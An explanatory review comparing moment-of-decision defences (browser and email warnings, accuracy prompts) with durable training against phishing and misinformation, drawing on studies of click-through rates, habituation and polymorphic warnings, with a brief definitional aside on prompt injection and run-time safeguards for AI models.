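# Warnings and prompts at the moment of decision versus lasting training against manipulation

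## What is the difference between protecting a decision and training a person?

Phishing is a form of fraud in which a message or website poses as a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access. Misinformation is false or misleading information. The review *Countering Misinformation* includes true statements that mislead because they lack context. Both phishing and misinformation cause harm through people's actions, such as clicking on a link, typing in a password or passing a story on. Defences that work on the person take two main forms. A warning, reminder or delay can reach people just as they are about to act, or a course can train them beforehand to recognise manipulation without help.

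### One email and one headline

Suppose a hospital employee receives an email that appears to come from the payroll office. According to the email, her salary payment has failed and she must confirm her details through a link. The link leads to a copy of the hospital's login page.

A defence against a phishing email can begin weeks before the email arrives. The recipient might take a class, or play a game such as Anti-Phishing Phil, which teaches players to spot fraudulent sites by oddities in their web addresses. When she opens the email, her mail program can show a warning banner or highlight the sender's real address. When she clicks a link to an unfamiliar site, an add-in called TORPEDO can delay it for a few seconds so that she has time to read where it leads. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes how Chrome and Firefox regularly fetch a list of suspicious sites from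 Google's Safe Browsing service. If the address is on the list, the browser confirms with the service that the entry is still valid and then shows a full-page warning. This warning is important because people who have already clicked on a phishing link rarely notice that the login form behind it is fake.

That last observation comes from *SoK* (Franz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), a review of 64 papers on defences that phishing targets can see or act on. Of these papers, 23 covered defences before the decision, 31 during it and 11 after it. Only one paper combined defences from different stages.

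A man scrolling through a social media feed sees a false headline about a new tax on vegetable gardens. *The Online Misinformation Engagement Framework* (Geers, Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 2023) divides such an encounter into four stages. The first came earlier, when he chose his sources, and a credibility label on the account might have put him off following it. Second, he selects what to read, and a warning label on the post could make him scroll past. Third, if he reads the post, he may evaluate it. A skill such as lateral reading, which means leaving the page to see what other sources say about it, helps here. Fourth, he reacts. Before he shares the post, the platform can show an accuracy prompt, a short message or question that turns his attention to whether content is true without identifying which content is false. Or it can add a friction prompt, an extra step or pause before the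 post goes out, such as asking whether he wants to read the article first.

People do not always go through these stages in order, and they skip some of them. For example, many share posts without reading beyond the headline. Even the best training in evaluating news does not help a reader who never starts to evaluate it.

The two cases also differ in whether the last-minute defence gives the person new information. The browser warning shows the employee that the address is on a list of suspicious sites, which she did not know. An accuracy prompt contains no facts about the headline, so it can work only if the man already has some ability to tell true from false and was not using it.

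### Moment-of-decision defences and durable training

A moment-of-decision defence, also called a just-in-time intervention, is a warning, reminder or delay that appears when a person is about to click, share or post. An active warning, such as a full-page browser warning, interrupts the task and requires a response, while people can ignore a passive one, such as a coloured icon in a toolbar, and carry on.

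Durable training is teaching meant to change how a person judges later attempts at manipulation, when no prompt is present. It can use classes, games or videos. One widely studied form is inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines, which warns people of a coming manipulation attempt and shows them a weakened example with its refutation.

A moment-of-decision defence covers only the cases somebody has built it to catch. No browser warning appears for a phishing site that is too new to be on the list, or for a fraudster who telephones. Training stays with the person in every setting, but she has to remember it and think of it while she is busy with something else. The hospital employee is trying to get through her inbox, and looking for fraud is at best a side task.

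### Nudges and boosts

Behavioural scientists draw a related distinction between nudges and boosts. In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension plan, where employees may leave but most do nothing and so stay in. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast this with a boost, which aims to improve a person's competence and lets her decide whether to use it. Their practical test is to remove the intervention, which was probably a nudge if behaviour returns to what it was and more likely a boost if the change persists.

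A browser warning fits the definition of a nudge well. In *Personalized Security Messaging*, Malkin, Mathur and colleagues point out that the user sees the warning in place of the site and must take extra steps to continue, so turning back is the default. Browsers don't block the site outright because some users might then switch to a browser that does not detect the threat, or turn the protection off for good. *Countering Misinformation* classes accuracy prompts as nudges too, but inoculation and media literacy lessons as boosts.

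The difference between moment-of-decision defences and training does not exactly match the difference between nudges and boosts. Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as "educative" nudges because they appeal to deliberation, whereas a default works through inertia. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that educative nudges largely overlap with what they call short-term boosts, which are local fixes that help with the problem at hand and need some motivation and skill from the user.

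A medical example in *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024) shows how the same idea can be used to protect a decision or to train a person. In the example, 10% of a clinic's walk-in patients have sepsis. Certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. Most people find it hard to work out from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. It is easier with counts. Of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show them too, so 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, or about 47%. A health authority's leaflet that prints these counts is a short-term boost, because it helps readers with this one problem. Teaching people to convert percentages into counts themselves is a long-term boost. In a 2001 experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, the skill showed no drop after 15 weeks.

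The app one sec is another mixed case. It makes people wait a few seconds whenever they open a site they want to use less. The pause acts at the moment of decision, but the user set it up herself, and Herzog and Hertwig count learning to arrange one's own surroundings as a boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also acknowledge a complication with the test of removal, which is that a nudge people meet every day may leave a habit that continues after the nudge is removed.

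One pair of terms describes when a defence acts, and the other describes whether it changes the setting or the person. Neither distinction tells us which defence works better. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue for more boosting, but they say that in their main example, saving for retirement, the relative effectiveness of the two approaches is an empirical matter.

Embedded training shares features with both decision protection and training. An organisation sends its staff a simulated phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link immediately sees a page with a lesson. Employees who do not click get no lesson. The lesson has the timing of a just-in-time intervention because the click triggers it, but it comes too late to affect that click, so Franz and colleagues class it as post-decision. It counts as training because it is meant to help employees with later emails. It may also work simply by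 reminding them that phishing exists and that their employer is checking, and this ambiguity matters for the dispute over how much embedded training achieves.

### How researchers measure protection

The usual measure for warnings is the click-through rate, the share of displayed warnings that people bypass to continue to the page. A lower rate is normally better. Akhawe and Felt put the ideal for phishing warnings close to 0%, because the Safe Browsing list rarely flags a legitimate site. The rate doesn't distinguish between people who didn't read the warning and people who read it and decided, perhaps rightly, that it was a false alarm. Some phishing papers use "click-through rate" for a different quantity, the share of people who click on the phishing link itself.

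That second quantity is better called the failure rate, the share of recipients who fall for a simulated attack, usually by clicking on its link. It depends heavily on the bait. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a large hospital study, found that dull emails drew clicks from 1–2% of staff, while others drew clicks from 30% or more. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a talk on the same experiment, Dameff (2025) said, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A company whose failure rate drops from 20% in January to 8% in June may have trained its staff well, or it may have sent a less convincing email in June. To tell which, it needs a control group that receives the same emails and no training.

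Many experiments with headlines measure sharing discernment, the rate at which people share true items minus the rate at which they share false ones. If readers share 40% of true headlines and 25% of false ones, their discernment is 15 points. Suppose that after a lesson they share 30% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones. False headlines now spread less, which is a benefit, but discernment is still 15 points because readers have become warier of all headlines. Geers and colleagues cite a reanalysis of earlier inoculation studies in which the treatment seemed to make people call more news false, including true news, without making them better at telling the two apart.

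A change in any of these measures can sound large or small depending on how a researcher reports it. If 10% of untrained employees click on a simulated phishing email and 8% of trained ones do, the absolute change is 2 percentage points, and the relative change is 2 divided by 10, or 20%. In a workforce of 1,000, training would prevent 20 clicks and leave 80. The same relative fall of 20% would be 6 points from a starting rate of 30%, but only 0.2 points from a starting rate of 1%.

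Herzog and Hertwig, in *Kompetenzen mit Boosts stärken*, give a starker case from medicine, in which a rise from 1 to 2 women in 7,000 is described as a "100%" increase in risk. They advise asking for both absolute figures when someone quotes a relative one. The same advice applies to phishing research by Ho and colleagues. They report that employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but call the effect small in absolute terms.

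The value of a 2-percentage-point reduction depends on what the attacker needs. If a single click is enough to let an intruder in, the risk is the chance that at least one person clicks. For a team of 20 who decide independently, that chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, when each person has a 10% chance of clicking, and it is still about 81% when each has an 8% chance. If each click instead costs a separate sum of money, reducing clicks by a fifth also reduces the loss by a fifth.

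### Minutes and months

Researchers often test people straight after treating them, because it is cheap and nobody drops out. When the goal is lasting training, such a result is weak evidence of later behaviour. A few minutes after a lesson on phishing, participants remember it well and can guess what the next task is about. The lesson still acts as a reminder, so a good score reflects both the skill they gained and their temporary alertness. Researchers can separate the two only by testing people after the alertness has worn off.

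In several studies that Ho and colleagues review, people did better on security quizzes right after training, but four to five months later they did no better than before it. In another study, the gain was gone after one month. Training effects can last longer, as in the experiment on percentages and counts, where they lasted 15 weeks. But Franz and colleagues found that most papers in their sample looked only at short-term effects, and that only 16 of 51 experiments took place in a real-world setting. Many of the others made spotting phishing the participant's main task, which it is not at work. When a training effect fades, a booster (a later reminder or short repeat of the training) may restore it.

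Time poses a different problem for moment-of-decision defences. People do not have to remember a warning that appears each time they decide, but they may pay less attention to the hundredth warning than to the first. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens as a stimulus keeps recurring without consequence. An experiment that shows each participant only one warning cannot detect this effect.

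### Terms for AI models

Developers of AI systems face the same choice between guarding the moment of decision and preparing in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During training, developers adjust a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its responses. These numbers normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its rules. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email to be summarised, so it resembles phishing with the model as the target. Developers can respond with a run-time safeguard, a check or instruction that applies while the model is in use, such as a classifier that screens inputs and outputs. They can also try training-time hardening,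 which changes the parameters so that the model itself resists attack.

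## Do browser and email warnings stop people from being phished?

A browser warning protects someone from a phishing site only if the browser recognises the site and the person heeds the warning. Studies of Chrome and Firefox users suggest that most people do heed it. The bigger weakness is that browsers fail to recognise many phishing sites, especially new ones.

### How a browser decides to warn

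Microsoft's Edge checks addresses with Defender SmartScreen, and Chrome and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing list, according to *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* (2024). Because such lists miss new sites, Chrome also examines pages as they load. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024), Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues analysed several years of Chrome's source code to determine how this second check works.

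Chrome regularly downloads two machine-learning models from Google. One scores a page's address, wording and underlying structure, and the other scores its appearance. If either score passes a threshold, Chrome shows a warning and reports the address to Google. If a separate check by Google's servers also classifies the page as phishing, Google adds it to the Safe Browsing list, which protects users of other browsers too.

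Someone who clicks through a phishing warning still has to type in her password before the attacker gains anything, so the click-through rate somewhat overstates how many people become victims.

Suppose 100 people each follow a link to a different phishing site. If the browser recognises 70 of the sites and 80% of the people who see a warning turn back, the warnings stop 56 of the 100 visits. Another 14 people ignore their warning, and 30 never see one. The click-through rate is 20% because it counts only the 70 people who saw a warning.

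### Do people turn back?

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) tested browser warnings in a laboratory with 60 participants, who thought the study was about online shopping. Each participant used their own credit card to buy two cheap items, such as a box of paper clips from Amazon. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them a phishing email that appeared to come from the shop and asked them to follow a link about the order. The timing made the emails very convincing, and 97% of participants followed at least one link. The researchers wanted the emails to be convincing because a warning matters most to someone who believes the site is real.

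None of the 20 participants who used Firefox, which showed an active warning, gave their details to a phishing site. Of the 20 who used a version of Internet Explorer with an active warning, 9 gave their details. So did 9 of the 10 who had only a passive warning and 9 of the 10 who had no warning. 79% of participants heeded the active warnings, while only one of the 10 heeded the passive one.

The passive warning failed partly because of its design. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and if the person was already typing by then, a keystroke dismissed it. Two of the ten participants never saw it. So the experiment is better evidence against this box than against passive warnings in general.

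Internet Explorer's active warning looked too familiar. Half of the people in that group said they had seen it before, probably because the browser used a similar page for less serious problems. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." But the researchers grouped people by the browser they already used, so the Firefox users may also have been more cautious to begin with.

The warnings protected some people who did not understand them, but left those people no better prepared for the next phishing email. Two participants closed the warning without reading it, went back to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times, before deciding the website was broken. Of those who heeded the warnings, 32% thought the shops would now cancel their orders, because they still believed the emails were genuine.

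Laboratory results can mislead in either direction, since people may feel safe in a university building or may want to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt instead measured what people did on their own computers. In mid-2013 they collected records of 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data. About 486,000 of these were phishing warnings. Users clicked through 9.1% of them in Firefox and 18.0% in Chrome, so users of both browsers turned back at more than four in five.

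Technical skill did not seem to help. Linux users, who tend to be technically minded, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings in Firefox and 31.0% in Chrome. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing, so they had no good reason to click through more often than other users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more confident in their computers' security, or more curious about what the browser has blocked.

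### Why Chrome users ignored a different warning

The same records show how much the response depends on the warning. A browser also warns people when it cannot confirm that a connection is secure and leads to the genuine site. An eavesdropper on the network can trigger this warning, but so can a badly configured server, and false alarms are common. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70.2% of these warnings in Chrome, against 33.0% in Firefox.

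They considered five explanations for the 37-point gap. The evidence did not support an obvious one, the extra effort of clicking three times to continue in Firefox rather than once in Chrome. Phishing warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users still clicked through them more often. And about 85% of the people who reached Firefox's final dialog box went on to confirm. Most people seem to decide once, and another click does little to change their minds.

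Another explanation is that Chrome did not let users bypass connection warnings on certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter. People would probably have heeded many of those warnings, but the click-through rate excludes them. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. A user who turned back from one site but visited another nine times despite its warning would see two warnings in Firefox and bypass one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same behavior would produce ten warnings and nine bypasses, a rate of 90%. The repeated warnings may also have led Chrome users to pay less attention to each one.

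The remaining possible explanations for the gap were the warning's design and differences between the two browsers' users. To separate these, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*, showed a copy of Firefox's warning to randomly selected Chrome users. The copy lowered click-through from 67.9% to 56.1%. Allowing for Firefox's final dialog box, which they did not copy, they estimate that design explained between a third and a half of the gap.

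It was less clear which part of the design mattered. The researchers added a drawing of a policeman, on the theory that people behave better when they feel watched, but it had no useful effect. Removing the human figure from the Firefox copy or restyling that copy in Google's colours made no useful difference either. An extra click again deterred hardly anyone, since 98% of those who took the first step past the warning also took the second.

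### More compliance without much more understanding

Google then redesigned the connection warning, as described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015). The team mainly wanted people to understand the warning, and wanted those who didn't to stay away from the site anyway. They cut the technical terms and wrote one short sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card numbers. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", an approach they call opinionated design.

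Internet users answered short questions that tested their understanding of the warning, which was pictured alongside. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored it while checking email. The choices were that a hacker might read the email, which is correct, or that the computer might get malware. With the old text, 37.7% answered correctly. With the new text, 49.2% did, which is about what guessing would produce. The new text did not improve answers to a second question, about which data were at risk.

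Compliance changed far more. In a month-long experiment with users of test versions of Chrome, 30.9% turned back at the old warning and 58.3% at the new one. In a third group, which saw the new text in the old layout, 32.1% turned back, so nearly all of the gain came from the visual design. After Google released the redesign to everyone in August 2014, compliance rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% around the new year.

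The redesign changed the buttons and hid the link at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which change had more effect. Hiding the link adds a click, but earlier results suggest that an extra click is a weak deterrent. Felt and colleagues think that hiding the link also signals to people what the browser recommends, which might matter more than the added effort.

Obeying a warning without understanding it is good enough if the warning is usually right. Phishing warnings almost always are, so people who obey them blindly lose very little. Connection warnings are often false alarms, and the researchers could not tell which of the warnings in their study came from real attacks. The new design probably kept some people from visiting harmless sites.

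These field figures date from 2013 to January 2015. The redesign arrived in Chrome 37, and Chrome had reached version 142 by November 2025. The experiments are still good evidence that design affects behaviour, but the percentages may not describe how people respond to today's warnings.

### Warnings inside the email

An email program can warn people earlier than a browser can, while they are still looking at the link. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (Petelka, Zou and Schaub, 2019) compared several such warnings in a study of 701 people recruited online. Participants worked through ten emails in a simulated inbox, three of which contained a phishing link, and reported whether the links worked.

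Some participants saw a banner above the email, similar to the one in Gmail. Others saw a warning beside the suspicious link that displayed the link's real address, either all the time or only when they hovered over the link. For half of the people with these link warnings, the researchers also used what they call forced attention, disabling the original link so that people could continue only by clicking the real address inside the warning.

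| Warning | Phishing links followed |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner above the email | 44.0% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Beside the link, on mouse-over | 30.4% |
| Beside the link, always visible, with forced attention | 15.6% |
| Full-page browser warning | 11.8% |
| Beside the link, on mouse-over, with forced attention | 8.7% |

The warning's position and the disabled link both made a clear difference, but it hardly mattered whether the warning appeared at once or on mouse-over. People clicked on safe links at about the same rate in every group, so the warnings did not discourage them from clicking links in general. The browser warning's good result is less reliable because participants only had to find out whether a link worked, and they may have taken the full-page warning as the answer and stopped there.

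In a larger experiment with 1,320 participants, *Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, compared forced attention, now renamed focused attention, with a delay of two to five seconds before the link became clickable. People followed 87.5% of phishing links with no warning and 43.9% with one. Among those who saw a warning, the rate was 38.5% with focused attention and 49.2% without it. A delay had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.5% to 42.2%. With both, the rate was 37.5%. Longer delays did not work clearly better than short ones.

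The researchers hoped that these measures would make people examine the address. To test this, they also attached a warning to one harmless link in each inbox. People who judged addresses well should have followed this link much more often than the phishing links. With focused attention, participants followed it only 32.8% of the time. They had seen three warnings by then, which may have made them more careful, but the result looks more like obedience to the warning than better judgement. Some participants did study the address but still couldn't tell whether it was real. One found "westernunion-pay.com" suspicious, but said that "for all I know, that's their actual website."

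The click-through rates in both experiments are probably higher than they would be in a real inbox. In the larger one, 59% of participants said they had clicked on links because it felt safe in a study. The supposedly dangerous links also led to the companies' genuine sites, and 131 people mentioned that this made them trust the warnings less or click through later ones. The differences between groups are more reliable, because these problems affected all the groups that saw warnings.

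### Warnings about sites people trust

People are less likely to believe a warning about a site they know. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) studied nearly 3.9 million Chrome warnings about malware (software that harms or spies on a computer). Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before, compared with 13.1% for sites that were new to them. The daily rate for familiar sites ranged from about 16% to 54%.

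A survey by the same researchers helps explain why. In one version, 37% of respondents said they would continue to YouTube despite a malware warning, while 3% would continue to a blog they had never heard of. Many assumed that a famous site could not be infected and that the browser had made a mistake. This reasoning is sensible but can fail, because attackers sometimes break into respectable sites or their advertising networks.

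In February 2013 an attack of this kind led Chrome to show warnings on YouTube and ABC News. News outlets reported the problem and advised people to heed the warnings, and the overall click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%. People seem willing to doubt a site they trust when a source other than the browser confirms the danger.

Unlike a malware site, a phishing site is usually one the person has never visited. But it imitates a site she knows, so she may judge the warning by the reputation of the company it copies. Several people who ignored the warnings in the shopping experiment told Egelman and colleagues that they trusted Amazon or eBay. One checked the address bar, saw a name that began with "amazonaccounts" and thought the site was real.

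### Phishing sites that trigger no warning

Browser warnings can't help when the browser fails to recognise a phishing site. These sites are often short-lived, and Pourmohamad and colleagues cite earlier research finding that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before it is added to a blocklist. They also set up harmless imitation phishing sites to test how quickly Google would block them. In April 2023, Google blocked 10% within an hour and 51% within seven days. Sites that used cloaking, which hides the phishing page from automated scanners, mostly stayed off the blocklist.

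Chrome's own examination of pages is meant to close this gap, but it recognised only 14% of phishing sites. It consistently missed those without a login form, and attackers could also evade it by adding an excessive number of elements to a page. When the researchers reported their early findings in 2021, the Chrome team agreed with them and said it was working on better detection. The system improved over the following two years.

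In November 2025, AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests security software, tested browsers against 250 phishing addresses. Chrome blocked 41%, Edge 65% and Firefox 74% (*Anti-Phishing Comparative Test*, 2025). None of the three blocked any of 250 legitimate addresses. Chrome had blocked 70%, 63% and 50% of phishing addresses in the year's earlier rounds. In the next round, in January 2026, it blocked 72%, according to the blog post *Microsoft Edge* (2026).

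These swings are too large to be chance, even with only 250 addresses per round. They are also strange, because Chrome and Firefox both use Safe Browsing yet were 33 points apart in November. The mix of addresses may have changed, or Google may have changed something in Chrome. At least three security vendors supported the test, which may matter because security products compete with browsers' free protection. The consumer organisation Which? acknowledges that its own similar test gives a site that nobody visited the same weight as one that attackers shared widely. Email and messaging services also filter out some phishing links before anyone can click them.

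A rough calculation still shows that more phishing visits get through because browsers miss the site than because people ignore the warning. If people heed 82% of Chrome's phishing warnings, as they did in 2013, a browser that recognises 41% of phishing sites stops 34% of visits. Getting everyone to heed the warnings would raise that to 41%, while raising detection to 72% would raise it to 59% even if people still heeded only 82% of warnings. Better detection seems possible, since two of the antivirus products in the November test blocked 95% of the phishing addresses without a false alarm.

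People who are used to seeing their browser block phishing sites might take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, which would make the sites it misses more harmful. Researchers who study fact-checking labels on news describe a similar problem, which they call the implied truth effect. When some false headlines carry a label, readers may find the unlabelled ones more believable.

There is a little evidence of this for phishing. Egelman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were less suspicious of fraudulent sites that showed no warning after reading a help file. In the larger email experiment, people who saw warnings followed between 52% and 60% of the harmless, unlabelled links, compared with 68% in the group that saw none, so the warnings may instead have made them slightly more wary of everything. But in both email experiments, the groups that saw warnings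 saw one on every phishing link. A proper test would have to label only some phishing links and count how many people fall for the unlabelled ones.

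## Why do people stop noticing warnings, and can design prevent it?

People who see the same warning repeatedly tend to heed it less. Some have stopped looking at it, which is called habituation. Others look at it but carry on because they remember that it is usually a false alarm. The two groups need different remedies, because a new design may regain the attention of people who have stopped looking but will do little for those who have good reason to think the warning is wrong.

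### How habituation works

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) cites research that found it in every organism studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. Habituation is useful because an animal that reacted to every harmless sound would waste energy it needs for real threats.

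The paper explains habituation to warnings with a theory from 1970. When a person first sees a warning, her brain forms a mental model of it. Each time she sees the warning again, her brain automatically compares it with the model, which grows stronger with each repetition. If the two match, the brain areas that process the image respond less strongly. Her eyes rest on fewer parts of the warning, and she relies on her memory of it instead of reading it. If she closed it last time, she is likely to close it again.

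People who have stopped noticing a warning can start noticing it again if they don't see it for a while, because their memory of it fades and it looks newer when it returns. Changing its appearance can also bring back their attention, because the warning no longer matches what they remember. Designers can therefore show a warning less often or vary how it looks.

Vance and colleagues argue that habituation is a biological response, not wilful carelessness by users, because the comparison is automatic. If they are right, telling people to pay more attention to warnings probably won't help much.

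Habituation can make people miss a change in what a warning says. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up experiment, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

A warning system can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose attackers interfere with 10 out of every million connections. A browser detects all 10 but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other connections because their servers are badly set up. It shows about 10,010 warnings, and only about 1 in 1,000 comes from a real attack.

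Now suppose heeding a warning takes a user five minutes, because she has to find what she wanted somewhere else, and sorting out her accounts after an attack would take her 20 hours. If 1 warning in 1,000 were real, heeding all 1,000 would take about 83 hours and prevent one attack, so she would be better off ignoring them all. She would break even if 1 in 240 were real. If 1 in 10 were real, heeding ten warnings would take her 50 minutes and save her 20 hours.

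These numbers are invented, but false alarms really are common. *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, a study of more than 300 million connection errors in Chrome, reports that harmless causes trigger hundreds of millions of browser warnings a month.

Whether it makes sense to heed a warning also depends on the site. An attack on someone's connection to her bank could do far more harm than one on her connection to a recipe blog. A person who ignores warnings on the blog but heeds them at the bank may be reasoning well, whereas someone who has stopped looking at warnings would treat both the same way.

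It can be hard to tell whether people ignore warnings because they no longer look at them or because they have learned that warnings rarely matter. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of these, 56% later said they had done so because they saw warnings every day, which could fit either explanation.

### Five days in a brain scanner

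Most early studies inferred habituation from people's behavior. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured it directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later showings. The study also tested polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next. These held people's attention better, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

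The scans took place in a single session, so they could not show whether attention returns the next day. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 on five consecutive days. Each day, each participant viewed 260 images in the scanner for three seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

The images included 40 security warnings, each of which appeared four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others were polymorphic, so they might have an added symbol or a red background, or they might jiggle or grow as they appeared. Participants rated how serious each warning was, which gave them a reason to keep looking. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and 20 of these were new each day. The researchers could separate habituation from tiredness by comparing repeated images with new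 ones.

The brain's response weakened over the four showings within a day, and in some areas also from one day to the next. The eye tracker recorded an average of 9.1 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. By this measure, attention fell by only about a fifth over the week, although the 2017 paper on the same experiment calls the loss "dramatic". The drop might have been larger if people had not had to rate the warnings.

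Attention partly recovered overnight. People made about 0.4 more fixations on a warning at its first showing each day than at its last showing the day before, regaining roughly half of what they had lost over a day's four showings. The scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but not clearly on the fifth.

Varying the appearance of warnings (making them "polymorphic") slowed habituation but did not stop it. The researchers' estimates imply that fixations fell about a third more slowly within a day for polymorphic warnings, and about a fifth more slowly over the week. Attention to polymorphic warnings did not recover more overnight, although the researchers had expected it to.

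This experiment has two limits. Nobody sees 160 warnings in half an hour at home, and attention is different from compliance. A person may barely glance at a warning and still obey it, because she recognises it and decided long ago to do so.

### Three weeks on people's own phones

Vance and colleagues then measured compliance in a more realistic setting. They built an app store for Android phones and told students it had no connection with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose, install and rank three apps from the store.

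Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. Just over a third of these permission warnings included something alarming, such as charging purchases to the user's credit card or recording from the microphone at any time. The researchers told students to reject any app that asked for such permissions. They quizzed the students briefly to make sure they knew which permissions were risky, and said that anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose course credit.

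Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part on at least seven days and were included in the analysis. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them and changed every time for the other 47. The researchers rotated the second group's designs every four days to keep them from becoming familiar.

Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end of the three weeks, students who saw the unchanging warning rejected only 55%, while those who saw the polymorphic one rejected 76%. Changing the warning's appearance therefore prevented 21 of the 32 percentage points of decline, or about two-thirds. As in the scanner, a rest helped, with students more likely to reject a risky app when at least a day had passed since their last warning.

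None of the apps did any harm, so students may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation, but point out that the apps were equally harmless in both groups. Since the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, crying wolf on its own is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. It could still explain some or all of the 11-point fall among students who saw polymorphic warnings.

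The setting was also somewhat artificial. Students had to install three apps a day to complete the task, and Android does not actually use the four risky permissions. Three weeks is too short to tell whether polymorphic warnings would keep their advantage for a year, and a company that used them might need to keep adding new designs.

Polymorphic warnings may also make it harder to spot the fake security warnings that scammers sometimes use, because the real one keeps changing. The experiment did not measure this effect. A smaller change might avoid the problem. In a 2007 laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when the position of its buttons varied.

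### What browser users say

Evidence from browsers suggests that habituation plays a smaller role. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings, and asked why they had heeded or ignored them. People gave many reasons, which varied with the situation. The researchers found no dominant failure, such as habituation, that kept people from making good decisions, and concluded that designers would have to correct a range of smaller misunderstandings.

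This does not contradict the phone experiment, partly because the students saw almost five warnings a day in the same app store, while Vance and colleagues note that people normally see security warnings infrequently. The phone experiment may be a better guide to jobs with constant prompts, such as approving an AI agent's commands.

The students also had to read each warning to know whether to reject the app, because nearly two-thirds of the warnings listed only harmless permissions. A browser's phishing warning, however, means the same thing every time, so someone can recognise it at a glance and turn back. Habituation to it may therefore reduce people's attention without making them less safe.

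Unlike the phone experiment, the survey also depends on people knowing why they acted, and they may not know that habituation has affected them because it is automatic. A user who clicked through a warning without reading it might later say, and sincerely believe, that she did so because she trusted the site. The survey shows that people can give many reasons for their choices, but it is weaker evidence of how often they stop paying attention.

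Other browser data suggest that people do not inevitably learn to ignore warnings. Light Blue Touchpaper (2018), a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge, summarised a talk about a large team's five years of work on Chrome's warnings. By then, users clicked through 21% of connection warnings, down from about 70% in 2013, and 5% of malware warnings. The team had changed both the warnings' design and the systems behind them, so these figures don't show which change helped most. But any habituation over those years was too weak to cancel out the improvements.

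There is also some evidence of habituation to browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that users bypassed the most common type of connection warning more often and more quickly than other types, and saw this as a sign of fatigue. But people would also behave this way if they had learned from experience that this warning was usually a false alarm.

### Showing fewer warnings

Browser makers can reduce both repetition and false alarms by showing fewer warnings. Google has tried to do this with a new Chrome warning about sites that use HTTP instead of HTTPS, the encrypted version. HTTP is older and does not encrypt the connection between the browser and the website, so someone else on the network can read or alter the page.

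Google waited years before interrupting people with warnings about HTTP sites. Chrome's developers wrote on the Chromium Blog (2016) that users do not see a missing "secure" icon as a warning, but also become blind to warnings that appear too often. They decided to label HTTP sites as insecure in gradual steps. Only a little over half of the pages loaded in desktop Chrome used HTTPS at the time, so a full warning on all the rest would have appeared constantly.

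By about 2020, the share had risen to between 95% and 99%. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome would turn on its "Always Use Secure Connections" setting for everyone in October 2026. With this setting, Chrome asks the user's permission before first opening a public site without HTTPS.

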